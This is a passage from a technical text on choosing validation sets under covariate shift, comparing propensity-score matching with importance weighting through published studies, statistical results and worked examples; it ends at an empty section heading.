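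Pan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of matching itself. They applied the procedure described in the previous section to one internal Uber dataset and seven public datasets from a 2018 contest about data that change over time. The public datasets had between 4,000 and 16 million training examples each.

The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. The baseline held out a random 25% of the training data. The table gives the average test AUC over thirty runs, with 95% confidence intervals, and the AUC of the classifier that separated training from test inputs.

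| Dataset | Training/test classifier | Random validation | Matched validation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 49% | 92.14 ± 0.20 | 92.12 ± 0.20 | −0.02 |
| RL | 98% | 64.07 ± 0.41 | 63.83 ± 0.47 | −0.24 |
| AA | 100% | 70.68 ± 0.06 | 68.74 ± 0.09 | −1.94 |
| B | 98% | 57.12 ± 0.14 | 55.23 ± 0.16 | −1.89 |
| C | 100% | 67.47 ± 0.71 | 65.08 ± 0.72 | −2.39 |
| D | 100% | 63.14 ± 0.15 | 62.72 ± 0.12 | −0.42 |
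| E | 100% | 81.93 ± 0.14 | 81.67 ± 0.32 | −0.26 |

On ADA, which had no detectable shift, the two kinds of validation set gave the same result. On each of the other six datasets, the matched set led to a lower AUC. The loss is clear on AA, B, C and D, but the confidence intervals overlap on RL and E.

The Uber data described riders in the Asia-Pacific region at four dates between November 2019 and February 2020. The models were trained on data from the first date and made predictions for the other three. Matching barely changed the test AUCs, which were 61.73%, 62.97% and 61.34% with random validation and 61.72%, 63.04% and 61.35% with matched validation. The AUC on the training data was 69.51% in both cases, which suggests that training stopped at about the same point with either validation set.

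The matched set did not give a much better estimate of target performance on the Uber data either. The AUC was 65.27% on the random validation set and 65.10% on the matched set, about 3.5 and 3.4 points above the result on the first test date. Choosing the stopping point on the same examples inflates a validation score a little, but probably not by three points. Either the matched riders did not resemble the later ones, or the relation between inputs and labels had changed, which matching on inputs could not have corrected.

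Pan and colleagues suspect that the propensity scores are noisy, so that matching reduces bias but adds enough variance to raise the total error. Their results from weighting the training examples by density ratio, which relies more heavily on the exact scores than matching does, only partly fit this explanation. Weighting did worse than matching on all six shifted public datasets, as expected if the scores are noisy, but it did slightly better than the baseline on the Uber data.

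The design of the experiment allows other explanations. Pan and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters in advance and used the validation set only for early stopping, ending training once ten more trees had brought no improvement on it. Early stopping does select one setting, the number of trees, but testing it gives little evidence of how well a matched set would work for choosing among dozens of hyperparameter combinations.

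The matched split also left fewer target-like examples for training than the random split did. This could make a model less accurate even if validating on the matched set identified the best number of trees. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the validation set, because no run used both kinds of validation set to choose among models trained on the same data.

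Such near-perfect separation leaves few close matches, so it is also doubtful that much matching took place. Pan and colleagues do not report how well balanced their matched sets were or how often they had to fall back on the highest scores. On the six shifted datasets, the "matched" set may have consisted mostly of target-like examples rather than close matches.

Dropping features worked better than either matching or weighting. Pan and colleagues removed the features that best predicted which population an example came from. With a random forest classifier, this raised the test AUC by 0.3 to 3.7 points on each of the six shifted public datasets. With boosted trees on the Uber data, removing 28 of the 309 features raised the AUC by 3.1 points on the first test date.

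Pan and colleagues end by asking how to design a validation process for choosing hyperparameters when the data drift. They tentatively suggest backtesting, which means training on older data and validating on newer data. This makes sense if the drift follows a steady process, so that the change from older to newer data resembles the change still to come.

### Keeping target-like examples in the training data

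In *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a way to validate on target-like examples without removing most of them from training. They predicted defaults at Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. The source was 247,276 loans from January 2018 to June 2019, and the target was 29,409 loans from the following fifteen months. A classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.968.

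Their method ranks the source loans by propensity score and applies five-fold cross-validation only to the top-ranked loans. Each model is trained on four-fifths of these target-like loans plus all the other loans, then validated on the remaining fifth. They compared this method with several other designs, trying many variants of most of them.

| Design | Variants tried | Best test AUC |
|---|---|---|
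| Random five-fold cross-validation on all loans | 1 | 0.7237 |
| The same, after dropping the oldest loans | 17 | 0.7256 |
| Training on older loans, validating on newer ones | 33 | 0.7220 |
| Random cross-validation, training weighted by propensity score | 1 | 0.7202 |
| Cross-validation within the most target-like loans, others dropped | 20 | 0.7315 |
| Training on all loans, validating only on the most target-like | 20 | 0.7327 |

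The last design gained 0.009 over random cross-validation, the opposite of the result at Uber. Part of the gain comes from hindsight, because Qian and colleagues tried twenty sizes for the target-like group and reported the one with the highest test AUC, a choice that requires the target labels. Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the designs based on dates were also picked this way, from 17 and 33 variants, and gained at most 0.002.

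A larger training set is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain. The best version did also train on more data. It validated on the top 40% of loans, so each fold held out 8% of the data and trained on 92%, compared with 80% in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. But the runner-up dropped a quarter of the loans, trained on only 60% of the data, and did nearly as well.

As at Uber, the hyperparameters were fixed and validation was used only to decide when to stop adding trees. The covariate shift assumption also may not hold here, because the study kept only loans that had already ended in repayment or default, although their full terms were three or five years. Newer loans had less time to end, so those in the target had reached an outcome unusually quickly. The same borrower details may therefore imply a different risk of default for these loans.

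The harm from holding back the most relevant examples is easier to see when the data are ordered by date. Qian and colleagues got worse results from validating on the latest loans than from ordinary cross-validation, even in the best variant, which held out only June 2019. They attributed this to leaving the month closest to the target out of training.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, measured that disadvantage on TabReD, a tabular benchmark whose test examples come from a later period. The benchmark's standard procedure validates on the newest labelled examples, a target-like set chosen by date rather than by propensity score. A random split improved test results by an average of 2.17% across eleven kinds of model.

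Cai and Ye then separated the two effects with three of the models. When they moved the training data closer in time to the test set and kept the validation and test sets the same, results improved by 1.62%. When they kept the training and test sets the same and chose validation data so that the time gap between training and validation was closer to the gap between training and test, results improved by 0.59%. The more realistic validation set therefore helped, but only about a third as much as more recent training data.

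The proposed solution is to train on the newest data and validate on the oldest. This assumes that data drift about as much backwards in time as forwards over the same interval. The split gained 2.18% over the standard procedure, as did a random split, but its results varied much less from run to run. The relation between inputs and labels can also change over time in these data, so the percentages may not apply to pure covariate shift, although the conflict between training and validation does.

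### Searches over many settings

No trial published by late 2026 appears to have run a full hyperparameter search once with a matched validation set and once with a random one, and compared the chosen models on target labels. The contest entrants compared a few models, and the Uber and credit-scoring trials tuned only the number of trees.

Later users of adversarial validation have often had aims other than choosing a validation set. *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation* (2023) describes a contest entry that validated on a single recent day of data. When its validation scores disagreed badly with the leaderboard, the team used classifiers to find and exclude shifting features, as Pan and colleagues had done. In plant breeding, *A marker weighting approach for enhancing within-family accuracy in genomic prediction* reduces the influence of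 genetic markers that differ most between training and test plants. Work on drug discovery has come closer to the original aim without using propensity scores. *Real-World Molecular Out-Of-Distribution* (2023) describes the shift at deployment by how far new molecules lie from the training set, and proposes a data-splitting method that narrows the gap between testing and deployment.

A proper trial would also need populations that are harder to tell apart than those at Uber or Lending Club. Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2025), in *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity*, converted the classifier's AUC into a dissimilarity score that runs from 0% at an AUC of 0.5 to 100% at an AUC of 1. They built 2,000 prediction tasks from two sets of map data, one synthetic and one on plant biomass in the Amazon basin, and compared three kinds of cross-validation. Random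 cross-validation usually gave the most accurate error estimates when dissimilarity was below 30%. At 90% or more, all three methods greatly underestimated the error.

By the same conversion, the Numerai data had a dissimilarity of 74%, the Lending Club data 94%, and the six shifted public datasets in the Uber study between 96% and 100%. Most of the evidence on target-like validation therefore comes from the range of dissimilarity where Wang and colleagues found that no split of the source data gave a good estimate. However, they did not test matched sets, and different classifiers would give somewhat different dissimilarity figures.

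*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) comes closest to a full hyperparameter search. It covers 112 hyperparameter configurations of a neural network, each trained under three kinds of split: one random, one that held out whole devices, and one that held out whole people. The last two imitate deployment by group membership, not by propensity score. The random runs also used a different learning-rate schedule from the others, which may explain part of the disagreement between them.

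The median precision was 0.992 with the random split, 0.797 on new devices and 0.532 on new people. The configurations also ranked differently, which matters more for choosing settings. Among 96 of them, the rank correlation between the random-split score and the score on new devices or new people was close to zero (−0.05 and −0.11, respectively). Among the 83 that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so the configurations that scored best on the random split tended to do worst on new devices and new people.

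## The bias a matched validation set introduces

In the experiments at Uber, matched validation sets led to slightly worse models than random ones. The experiments could not show why, but some likely reasons follow from how matching works. The balancing property makes a matched set representative only if every target example has a source partner with the same true propensity score. The property also applies only to the validation set, not to the training data left after matching.

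### Running out of matches

Suppose a matched set is to hold a fraction α of the labelled source data and to have exactly the target's mix of inputs. It needs α · n_source · p_target(x) examples with input x, while the source contains n_source · p_source(x) of them. There are enough only if α · p_target(x) ≤ p_source(x), or

w(x) ≤ 1/α for every x in the target.

With continuous inputs, the same count applies to small regions of similar inputs.

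In the three-group example, the largest density ratio is 5, for old patients, so a matched set can hold at most 20% of the source data. A set of that size contains 40 young patients, 60 middle-aged patients and all 100 of the source's old patients. Pan and colleagues suggest a validation share close to this limit, about 20%.

A matched set of 300 is too large because it needs 150 old patients and the source has only 100. The result depends on whether and how the remaining 50 places are filled.

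| The 50 missing old patients | Young / middle-aged / old | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged patients take their places | 60 / 140 / 100 | 0.280 | 0.235 |
| Their places stay empty | 60 / 90 / 100 | 0.296 | 0.238 |
| Old patients appear more than once | 60 / 90 / 150 | 0.330 | 0.248 |

Only the last row agrees with the true target errors. Filling the gap with middle-aged patients cuts B's lead from 0.082 to 0.045, and the lead keeps shrinking as the set grows. If each missing patient is replaced with one from the nearest age group that has patients to spare, A overtakes B once the set exceeds about 630 patients. A's lead reaches 0.022, the same as in ordinary validation, when the set includes all the source patients.

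More data of the same kind does not fix the problem. In *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement*, Sävje (2021) proved that matching in which each control can be used only once is in general inconsistent when some propensity scores exceed one half. An inconsistent estimate does not converge to the true value as the sample grows. Sävje studies treatment effects, so his treated people correspond to target examples and his untreated controls to source examples.

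He gives the example of a category that makes up 10% of a population and in which three-quarters of the people are treated. Controls in that category run out once a third of the treated have partners. The other two-thirds, 5% of the whole sample, must take partners from other categories. Doubling the sample doubles both the controls and the treated people in the category, so the same share of the treated must still find partners elsewhere.

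The bias arises because each control can be matched only once. The theorem assumes that the scores are known exactly, so a better classifier would not remove the bias. Sävje also extends the result to matching on other scores and on the raw traits.

His formula for the bias has a simple translation. Go down from the highest propensity score until source and target examples are equally numerous. Above that point, matching uses up every source example, however poor the fit. Below it, source examples are plentiful and the matches improve without limit as the data grow. The matched set then understates a candidate's target risk by

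(share of target examples above the point) × (their average loss − average loss of source examples above the point).

For the set of 300 with middle-aged substitutes, the error is 0.050 for A and 0.013 for B. An equal error for both candidates would not have changed their ranking. The error is larger for A because A's results differ more between old and middle-aged patients.

Sävje's limit of one half on the propensity score is equivalent to the limit of 1/α on w(x). The odds e(x)/(1 − e(x)) equal α · w(x) when the pool consists of the source data and the α · n_source target examples that need partners, so the score exceeds one half exactly when w(x) exceeds 1/α. An old patient's score is 0.83 in the pool of 2,000 patients but 50/150, or 0.33, in a pool with 100 target patients.

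The simplest remedy is therefore to match fewer target examples. In a medical study, this would mean discarding treated patients whose outcomes the researchers had worked to collect. In validation, the target examples have no labels, so leaving some out loses little in itself, but it makes the validation set smaller and the error estimates noisier. The table below is based on the assumption that the two models keep the error rates given earlier and make their mistakes independently within each age group.

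| Size of matched set | Old patients left for training | Chance that A has the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 14% |
| 100 | 50 | 8% |
| 200 | 0 | 3% |

More source data helps only if it includes more of the kind that is scarce. Sävje gives the example of a new treatment that few hospitals offer. Untreated patients are easy to find, but most come from other hospitals and may be poor comparisons. Likewise, adding 1,000 young city patients to the three-group source would double its size but halve the limit on α to 10%, so a matched set could still hold only 200 patients.

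Reusing source examples also avoids the bias. *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies* (2022) recommends reusing them over pair matching unless there is good reason to believe that no propensity score exceeds one half. But reuse counts a few people repeatedly and can leave hardly any old patients for training.

### What matching takes from the training data

A matched set removes a fraction α · w(x) of the source examples with input x, so it removes the largest fraction of the kinds of examples most typical of the target. The matched set of 100, for example, takes half of the old patients but only a thirtieth of the young ones.

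Removing the matched validation set leaves training data that are less like the target than the source was. The density ratio between the target and the training data becomes w(x) · (1 − α)/(1 − α · w(x)), which for old patients is 9 instead of 5. Every candidate then trains on fewer patients like those in the target, and its validation error will probably be higher than the error of a model trained on all the data.

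The loss can also change which setting is best. Suppose a third setting, C, has weaker regularisation than B. B and C have the same error among young and middle-aged patients, but C needs more data to do well on old patients. Its error on them is 0.34 after training on 50 old patients and 0.26 after training on 100, while B's stays at 0.30. On the matched set, C has an error of 0.268 and B has an error of 0.248, so B is selected. Trained on all the source data, C would have a target error of 0.228 and would be the better choice.

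Cai and Ye's results on data ordered by date suggest that losing relevant training data can outweigh the benefit of a more realistic validation set.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model with the chosen setting on all the labelled data, including the validation set, so that the final model learns from all 100 old patients. This does not correct a poor choice of setting, because refitting B does not reveal that C would have been better.

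Settings whose best values depend on the amount of data are affected most. In the special case of ridge regression that Patil and colleagues solved, the best penalty is proportional to the number of features per example, so a penalty tuned on a reduced training set is too strong for the full one. Refitting on all the data also leaves no validation set for early stopping, so the refit has to reuse the number of trees or training steps that suited the smaller set. No labelled examples remain to check the refitted model either.

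Rotating the held-out examples deals with more of the problem. One could draw five separate matched sets of 40 patients, each with 8 young, 12 middle-aged and 20 old, and train every candidate five times, leaving out one set each time. Each run would keep 80 old patients, and their density ratio would rise only from 5 to 6. The comparison would still use 200 validation patients, but it would take five times as much training. Qian and colleagues rotated their held-out loans this way, but chose them by highest score rather than by matching. Weighting an ordinary validation set also keeps most target-like examples in training.

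### Overshooting the target with the highest scores

Pan and colleagues' fallback, filling the validation set with the patients who have the highest propensity scores, makes both problems worse. In the three-group example, those are the 100 old patients. The errors on this set are 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B, compared with 0.330 and 0.248 on the target, so B's lead appears to be 0.20 instead of 0.082. The errors would probably be even higher in practice, since no old patients would be left for training.

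B happens to be the right choice, but the set would have favoured B after almost any shift towards older patients. Suppose the target were 55% young, 30% middle-aged and 15% old, only slightly older than the source. A would have a target error of 0.190 and B 0.199, and ordinary validation would correctly select A. Old patients would still have the highest scores, so the top 100 would still favour B by 0.20. Selecting by rank uses only the order of the scores and ignores the size of the shift, so it can do worse than no adjustment when the shift is mild.

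A larger set overshoots less. The 400 highest scores belong to 100 old and 300 middle-aged patients, on whom A has an error of 0.275 and B 0.240. However, the mix depends on the size of the set rather than on the target, and the set still contains no young patients. Random sampling in proportion to the density ratio avoids the overshoot, but it has the same limit as matching, w(x) ≤ 1/α, and takes just as many target-like examples from training.

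### Close matches and wrong scores

Even when source examples are plentiful, their scores seldom match those of the target examples exactly. Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens derived the size of the resulting bias in 2006 for matching in which controls can be reused, and Yang and Zhang (2020) summarise the result in *Multiply robust matching estimators of average and quantile treatment effects*. The matching discrepancy, which is the difference in expected outcome between an example and its match, causes a bias of order n^(−2/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of matching variables.

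With one, two or three matching variables, this bias shrinks faster than the random error, which is of order n^(−1/2). With four variables the two shrink at the same rate, and with more than four the bias eventually exceeds the random error. Halving the bias takes about 1.4 times as much data with one matching variable and 32 times as much with ten. The propensity score is a single variable, which is the main statistical argument for matching on it instead of on the traits themselves.

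These rates assume that closer partners become available as the data grow. Pimentel and Huang (2023), in *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs*, describe a common exception, matching within natural groups such as the patients of one hospital. Each hospital has a limited number of patients, so adding more hospitals does not give any patient a closer match.

The classifier that estimates the scores can also be wrong. Suppose half of the target patients are old and half smoke, but none of the old ones smoke. A classifier that adds an effect of age to an effect of smoking cannot represent this pattern. The matched set might then have the right share of old patients and the right share of smokers, but a quarter of it might be old smokers, who don't exist in the target. A candidate with an error of 0.60 on old smokers and 0.10 on everyone else would have an error of 0.225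 on this set and 0.10 on the target.

A balance check that compares only means would pass this set, because the standardised mean difference is zero for both age and smoking. Also checking products of traits would expose the problem, but fifty traits have 1,225 pairwise products, and a small validation set will be out of balance on many of them by chance. A more flexible classifier finds such patterns by itself, but it tends to push scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves fewer close matches.

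Matching on estimated scores can even give a less variable estimate than matching on the true ones. This is a later result by Abadie and Imbens, which Ulloa-Pérez, Carone and Luedtke (2024) build on in *Propensity score augmentation in matching-based estimation of causal effects*. Sävje's explanation is that estimated scores can adjust for chance differences between the two samples. The result requires a classifier of the correct form, so it doesn't apply to the smoking example.

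Some statisticians protect against a wrong classifier by also matching on a prognostic score, which summarises how a person's traits predict the outcome. According to Yang and Zhang, matching on both scores gives a consistent estimate if either model is correct. In validation, a prediction of each candidate's loss could serve as the prognostic score. Stuart prefers other approaches because the prognostic score requires a model of the outcome, which blurs the separation between designing a comparison and analysing it. The objection applies to validation too, since the labels used to judge the candidates would also influence the choice of validation set.

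### Target patients without a partner

When a caliper leaves some target examples unmatched, the validation set represents only the part of the target that resembles the source. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, accept this practice in medical and social research as long as researchers describe the population they actually studied. The practice is riskier for choosing a model, because the model will also make predictions for the unmatched patients.

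With 50 of the 300 places left empty, old patients make up 40% of the set instead of half. Drawing new target patients to fill the places would keep the set large but tilt the mix further towards patients who are easy to match. Counting each of the 100 old patients 1.5 times would restore the right mix. Sävje similarly concludes that matching with a caliper that narrows as the sample grows is consistent only if weights make up for the excluded examples, at some loss of precision. Weights can't help if a whole kind of patient has no partners. In that case one can only compare the unmatched patients with the matched ones and judge whether the candidates are likely to differ on the unmatched patients.

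### The dispute over matching on propensity scores

King and Nielsen mainly object to using propensity scores for matching at all. Because people with the same score can differ in their traits, matching on the score can at best imitate a completely randomised experiment, in which traits balance only on average. Matching on the traits themselves can imitate a blocked experiment, which balances the traits in the actual sample by grouping similar people before assigning treatments.

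King and Nielsen argue that once the matched groups look randomised, a narrower caliper discards people more or less at random, which makes the balance worse. They call this the propensity score matching paradox. For example, a treated group and a control group with one man and one woman each are perfectly balanced on sex. If we drop one person at random from each group, half the time we are left comparing a man with a woman.

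They demonstrated it on simulated data with two traits, fitting 512 regression models to each matched data set. As the caliper narrowed, the 512 estimates of the treatment effect first moved closer together and then spread much further apart. With Mahalanobis distance matching, which compares the traits directly after allowing for their scales and correlations, the spread kept shrinking. In both a survey on civic education in Kenya and data on foreign aid to developing countries, balance began to worsen as soon as they discarded the worst-matched pair. They found similar patterns in almost all of the more than 20 other data sets they examined.

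The finding matters for Pan and colleagues' procedure, which adjusts the caliper and matches again when the balance check fails. If each adjustment narrows the caliper, the matched set may shrink until chance differences make the balance worse. King and Nielsen recommend plotting imbalance against the number of discarded examples, which would show where the balance starts to worsen.

Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replied that the paradox comes from how King and Nielsen measured imbalance and bias. Differences within pairs that share a score are due to chance and fall in both directions, so they cancel out over many pairs, whereas distances cannot cancel because they are never negative. Wan simulated 5,000 data sets of 1,500 people with six caliper widths. The Mahalanobis distance between the groups fell as the caliper narrowed to 0.2 standard deviations, then rose as the sample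 shrank, as King and Nielsen would expect. But the average standardised mean difference, which keeps its sign, fell to about zero at that width and stayed there as the caliper narrowed further.

Wan also objected to King and Nielsen's measure of potential bias, which was the largest of the 512 estimates. The largest of many estimates is too high even if each one is unbiased, and Wan argued that researchers should choose one sensible model in advance. In the simulations, even models of the wrong form gave nearly unbiased estimates at the recommended caliper. Both sides agree that a very narrow caliper leaves a small sample with larger chance imbalances. They disagree about whether those imbalances are a flaw in the method when they average out over repeated samples.

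Much of this dispute is specific to causal effects. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) notes that, outside causal inference, matching is more often used to prepare data than as the basis for formal inference. Validation does not involve estimating a treatment effect or using the pairs. Only the overall mix of examples in the set matters, so distances within pairs are a poor measure of its quality. This favours Wan's side. The analyst can also choose how many target examples to match, so has less reason to shrink the set by repeatedly narrowing the caliper.

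However, Wan's advice to settle on one model in advance does not carry over to hyperparameter selection, because validation compares many candidates on one set and keeps the one with the lowest error. A chance imbalance in that set can decide which candidate wins, even if another set would have erred in the other direction. King and Nielsen's concern for balance in the sample at hand therefore applies here, perhaps more directly than to a medical study with a fixed analysis plan.

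How much exact age balance reduces the noise in a comparison depends on the candidate models. A set matched to 100 random target patients varies in its age mix as a random sample would. In the three-group example, the estimated gap between A and B then has a standard deviation of 0.062 if the models' mistakes are independent within age groups. Fixing the ages at exactly 20 young, 30 middle-aged and 50 old would reduce it only to 0.061, because most of the noise comes from which patients each model gets wrong. Exact balance would matter more if the two models mostly failed on the same patients, since much of that noise would then cancel.

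When a few traits clearly drive the errors, a reasonable compromise is to match exactly on those and use the propensity score for the rest. Stuart describes this combination, and King and Nielsen found it in 14% of the 230 applied studies they reviewed. They warn that it makes the paradox appear sooner because exact matching has already removed much of the imbalance, which is a reason to keep the caliper moderate.

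Matching on all the traits is harder to recommend. Stuart cites evidence that Mahalanobis matching works well with fewer than eight traits but less well with many. Coarsened exact matching, one of King and Nielsen's preferred alternatives, divides each trait into ranges and requires matches to share a range on every trait. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, found that it discards a lot of data when there are many traits, while wider ranges leave larger differences within each range. MatchIt's default rule creates 10 ranges per continuous trait for a sample of 300, so five such traits would produce 100,000 possible combinations.

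## The alternative of weighting the validation examples

Weighting reproduces the target's mix by counting validation examples unequally, rather than by leaving most source examples out, as matching does. We hold out source examples at random and multiply each one's loss by its density ratio w(x). In the three-group example, an old patient's loss is multiplied by 5 and a young patient's by 1/3.

Weighting can use any labelled example for validation, including the many young patients that a matched set would leave out. Because the validation set is a random split, the training data keeps the source's mix of patients, and the validation set isn't subject to the size limit that matching imposes. If the ratios used as weights are correct, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk.

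The weights matter in validation even for models flexible enough to train without them. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that very flexible models have high variance, so someone still has to choose the model's complexity, and the ordinary cross-validation scores used to choose it are biased under covariate shift.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed the standard version. Cut the source data into k parts T₁, …, T_k, let f_j be the model trained on everything except T_j, and compute

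R̂ = (1/k) Σ_j (1/|T_j|) Σ_{(x, y) in T_j} w(x) · ℓ(f_j(x), y).

Setting every w(x) to 1 gives ordinary cross-validation.

The proof that this works is short. Take the leave-one-out case, where each part is one example. The model f_j has never seen example j, so we can treat f_j as fixed. Let L(x) be its expected loss at input x, averaged over the labels that occur there. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in both populations, and therefore

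E_source[w(x) · L(x)] = ∫ [p_target(x)/p_source(x)] · L(x) · p_source(x) dx = ∫ L(x) · p_target(x) dx = R_target(f_j).

The source density cancels, which requires overlap. The expected value of each term in the average is then the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples, just as in ordinary leave-one-out validation without a shift. The argument holds for any loss, type of model or training method, so it covers error rates as well as squared errors. Sugiyama and colleagues note that earlier selection methods for covariate shift could not handle classification.

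Their first experiment fitted a straight line to a curve. The source inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25, so the target lay at the edge of the source. Training weighted each example by w(x)^γ, where the hyperparameter γ ranged from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the fit is unweighted, and at γ = 1 it uses the full weights. Over 1,000 repetitions with 150 source examples, choosing γ by ten-fold weighted cross-validation gave an average target error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for choosing by the target error itself.

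Those figures rely on known densities. When Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the densities, with only 100 unlabelled target inputs, the errors were slightly larger but the pattern was much the same. Density estimation was easy in this case because there was only one input variable and both distributions were bell-shaped.

### What the weights cost in precision

In the three-group example, a random validation set of 100 patients has, on average, 60 young, 30 middle-aged and 10 old patients. The total weights of these groups are 20, 30 and 50. When the set has exactly 60, 30 and 10 patients in the three groups, the expected weighted errors equal the true target errors, 0.330 for A and 0.248 for B, so weighting favours B.

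However, ten people carry half of the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (60 × 1/9 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 25) ≈ 35.

A matched set of 100 has 50 old patients and loses no precision to unequal weights, but it leaves only 50 old patients for training, while the weighted set leaves 90. The table compares the two methods, with and without rotation of the held-out patients. As before, it assumes that error rates stay fixed and that the two models' mistakes are independent within each age group.

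| Design | Old patients used in validation | Old patients in each training run | Effective sample size | Chance that A has the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched set of 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 8% |
| Weighted random set of 100 | 10 | 90 | 35 | 23% |
| Five matched sets of 40, in rotation | 100 | 80 | 200 | 3% |
| Weighted five-fold cross-validation | 100 | 80 | 349 | 1% |

With a single split, matching makes the validation estimate more precise by using old patients who could have been used for training. Rotation removes most of this conflict, and the two methods then perform almost equally well. Weighting adds hundreds of young and middle-aged patients to the comparison, but this adds little precision because about 90% of the remaining noise comes from the old patients, and both designs use the same 100 of them.

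Weighting does make better use of a fixed number of scarce examples. If only ten old patients are available for validation, a matched set has 20 members, and its estimate of the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.14. The weighted set of 100 also includes ten old patients, but its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.11.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights. For this comparison it is a little too high, because the models' results vary most among the old patients, who have the largest weights. A matched set of about 30 would be as precise as the weighted set of 100. The effective sample size also doesn't reflect how much the candidates differ in error. In the straight-line experiment, the 150 examples had an effective sample size of only about 10, but weighted validation still chose well because a bad exponent gave about five times the error of a good one.

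Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the exact variance of the weighted estimate for a fixed model:

Var(R̂) = (1/n) · ( E_target[w(x) · ℓ²] − R_target² ).

The formula for n labelled target examples would be the same except that it would not include w(x). Large weights therefore do the most harm where the model's losses are also large. If the loss varied little with x, the main factor would be the average weight on the target, which equals E_source[w²], the second moment of the weights on the source. In the three-group example this average is 2.87, so the effective sample size is 100/2.87, or about 35.

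The weights can have infinite variance even when the two populations overlap everywhere. *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2019) gives an example with two normal distributions whose means are one unit apart. The target has variance 1, and the weights have finite variance only if the source's variance is more than half that. With a narrower source, the estimate is still unbiased, but it may look stable for a long time and then jump when a rare example with a huge weight appears.

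### Lopsided errors in small samples

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. In the three-group example, about 35% of random ten-patient validation sets contain no old patients, and their weighted error for A averages 0.09, far below the true 0.330. Another 26% contain two or more old patients, and their weighted error for A averages more than 0.57. These less frequent high values offset the low ones over many validation sets, but anyone choosing a model has only one. In the sets without old patients, A also looks better than B.

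Kouw and Loog studied this skewness using a single input with a standard deviation of 1 in the target population and 0.75 in the source. They drew 10,000 validation sets of each size they tested and computed the weighted squared error of a fixed line on each set. With two examples per set, about twice as many sets underestimated the target risk as overestimated it. They then used each set to choose an amount to add to the line's slope. The best amount was 0.28, but the amounts chosen were about 1 too high with sets that underestimated the risk and about 2 too low with sets that overestimated it. These differences nearly vanished with 32 examples per set.

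The shift here was mild. The effective sample size is about 63% of the actual one, so 32 examples are equivalent to about 20. Few people would validate on two examples, but a stronger shift would require a larger validation set to reach the same point, and Kouw and Loog expect the same of problems with more inputs.

### Correcting for an unlucky sample

The weights themselves reveal some of the bad luck. On the source population their average is always exactly 1. If the weights in a validation set average more than 1, the set has too many target-like examples and its weighted losses are probably too high. Kouw and colleagues use this as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that moves together with the one we want to estimate. Their corrected estimate is

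R̂_β = (1/n) Σ [ w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) − β · (w(x) − 1) ].

For any fixed β the estimate remains unbiased, because the added term averages zero. The variance is smallest at

β* = Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w),

where it falls to 1 − ρ² times its former value, ρ being the correlation between the weighted losses and the weights. In practice we estimate β from the same validation data, which adds a bias of order 1/n, smaller than the random error.

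Suppose a random set of 100 has 57 young, 30 middle-aged and 13 old patients. The weights now average 1.14, and the expected weighted errors are 0.404 for A and 0.291 for B. The best β is 0.529 for A and 0.310 for B, so the corrections are 0.529 × 0.14 = 0.074 and 0.310 × 0.14 = 0.043, which bring the errors back to 0.330 and 0.248. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100 is simpler, but leaves the errors at 0.354 and 0.256.

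The correction improves the error estimates more than it improves the choice between models. Over repeated random validation sets, it cuts the variance of A's estimated error by 43% and B's by 23%, but cuts the variance of the difference between them by only 7%. An excess of old patients raises both estimated errors, so much of its effect cancels when we subtract one from the other. Most of the remaining variance in the difference comes from which patients each model gets wrong, at least when the mistakes are independent.

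Kouw and colleagues tested the control-variate correction on the choice of regularisation strength for a linear classifier, with 100,000 repetitions in each setting. On artificial data with 50 source examples, it made almost no difference on average. But in the tenth of data sets whose weights varied most, it avoided the much worse settings that plain weighted validation selected. On weather-station data used to predict days with high ozone, the corrected version had lower target risk both overall and in the tenth with the most variable weights.

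Reducing the weights directly is a cruder remedy. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this in training. One is the exponent γ. The other is relative weights, which replace w with w/(1 − a + a·w) for some a between 0 and 1 and so can never exceed 1/a. With a = 0.5, the weights of 1/3, 1 and 5 become 0.5, 1 and 1.67. Both methods improve stability but introduce some bias.

That trade-off often helps in training but can hurt in validation. Setting γ to 0.5 raises the effective sample size of the 100 patients from 35 to 76, but it also cuts the old patients' share of the weight from 50% to 26% and B's lead from 0.082 to 0.021. The noise falls by much less than the lead, so the chance of choosing A rises from 23% to almost 40%. Sugiyama and colleagues flattened the weights only in training and used the full weights to choose γ.

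### Weights in a learned feature space

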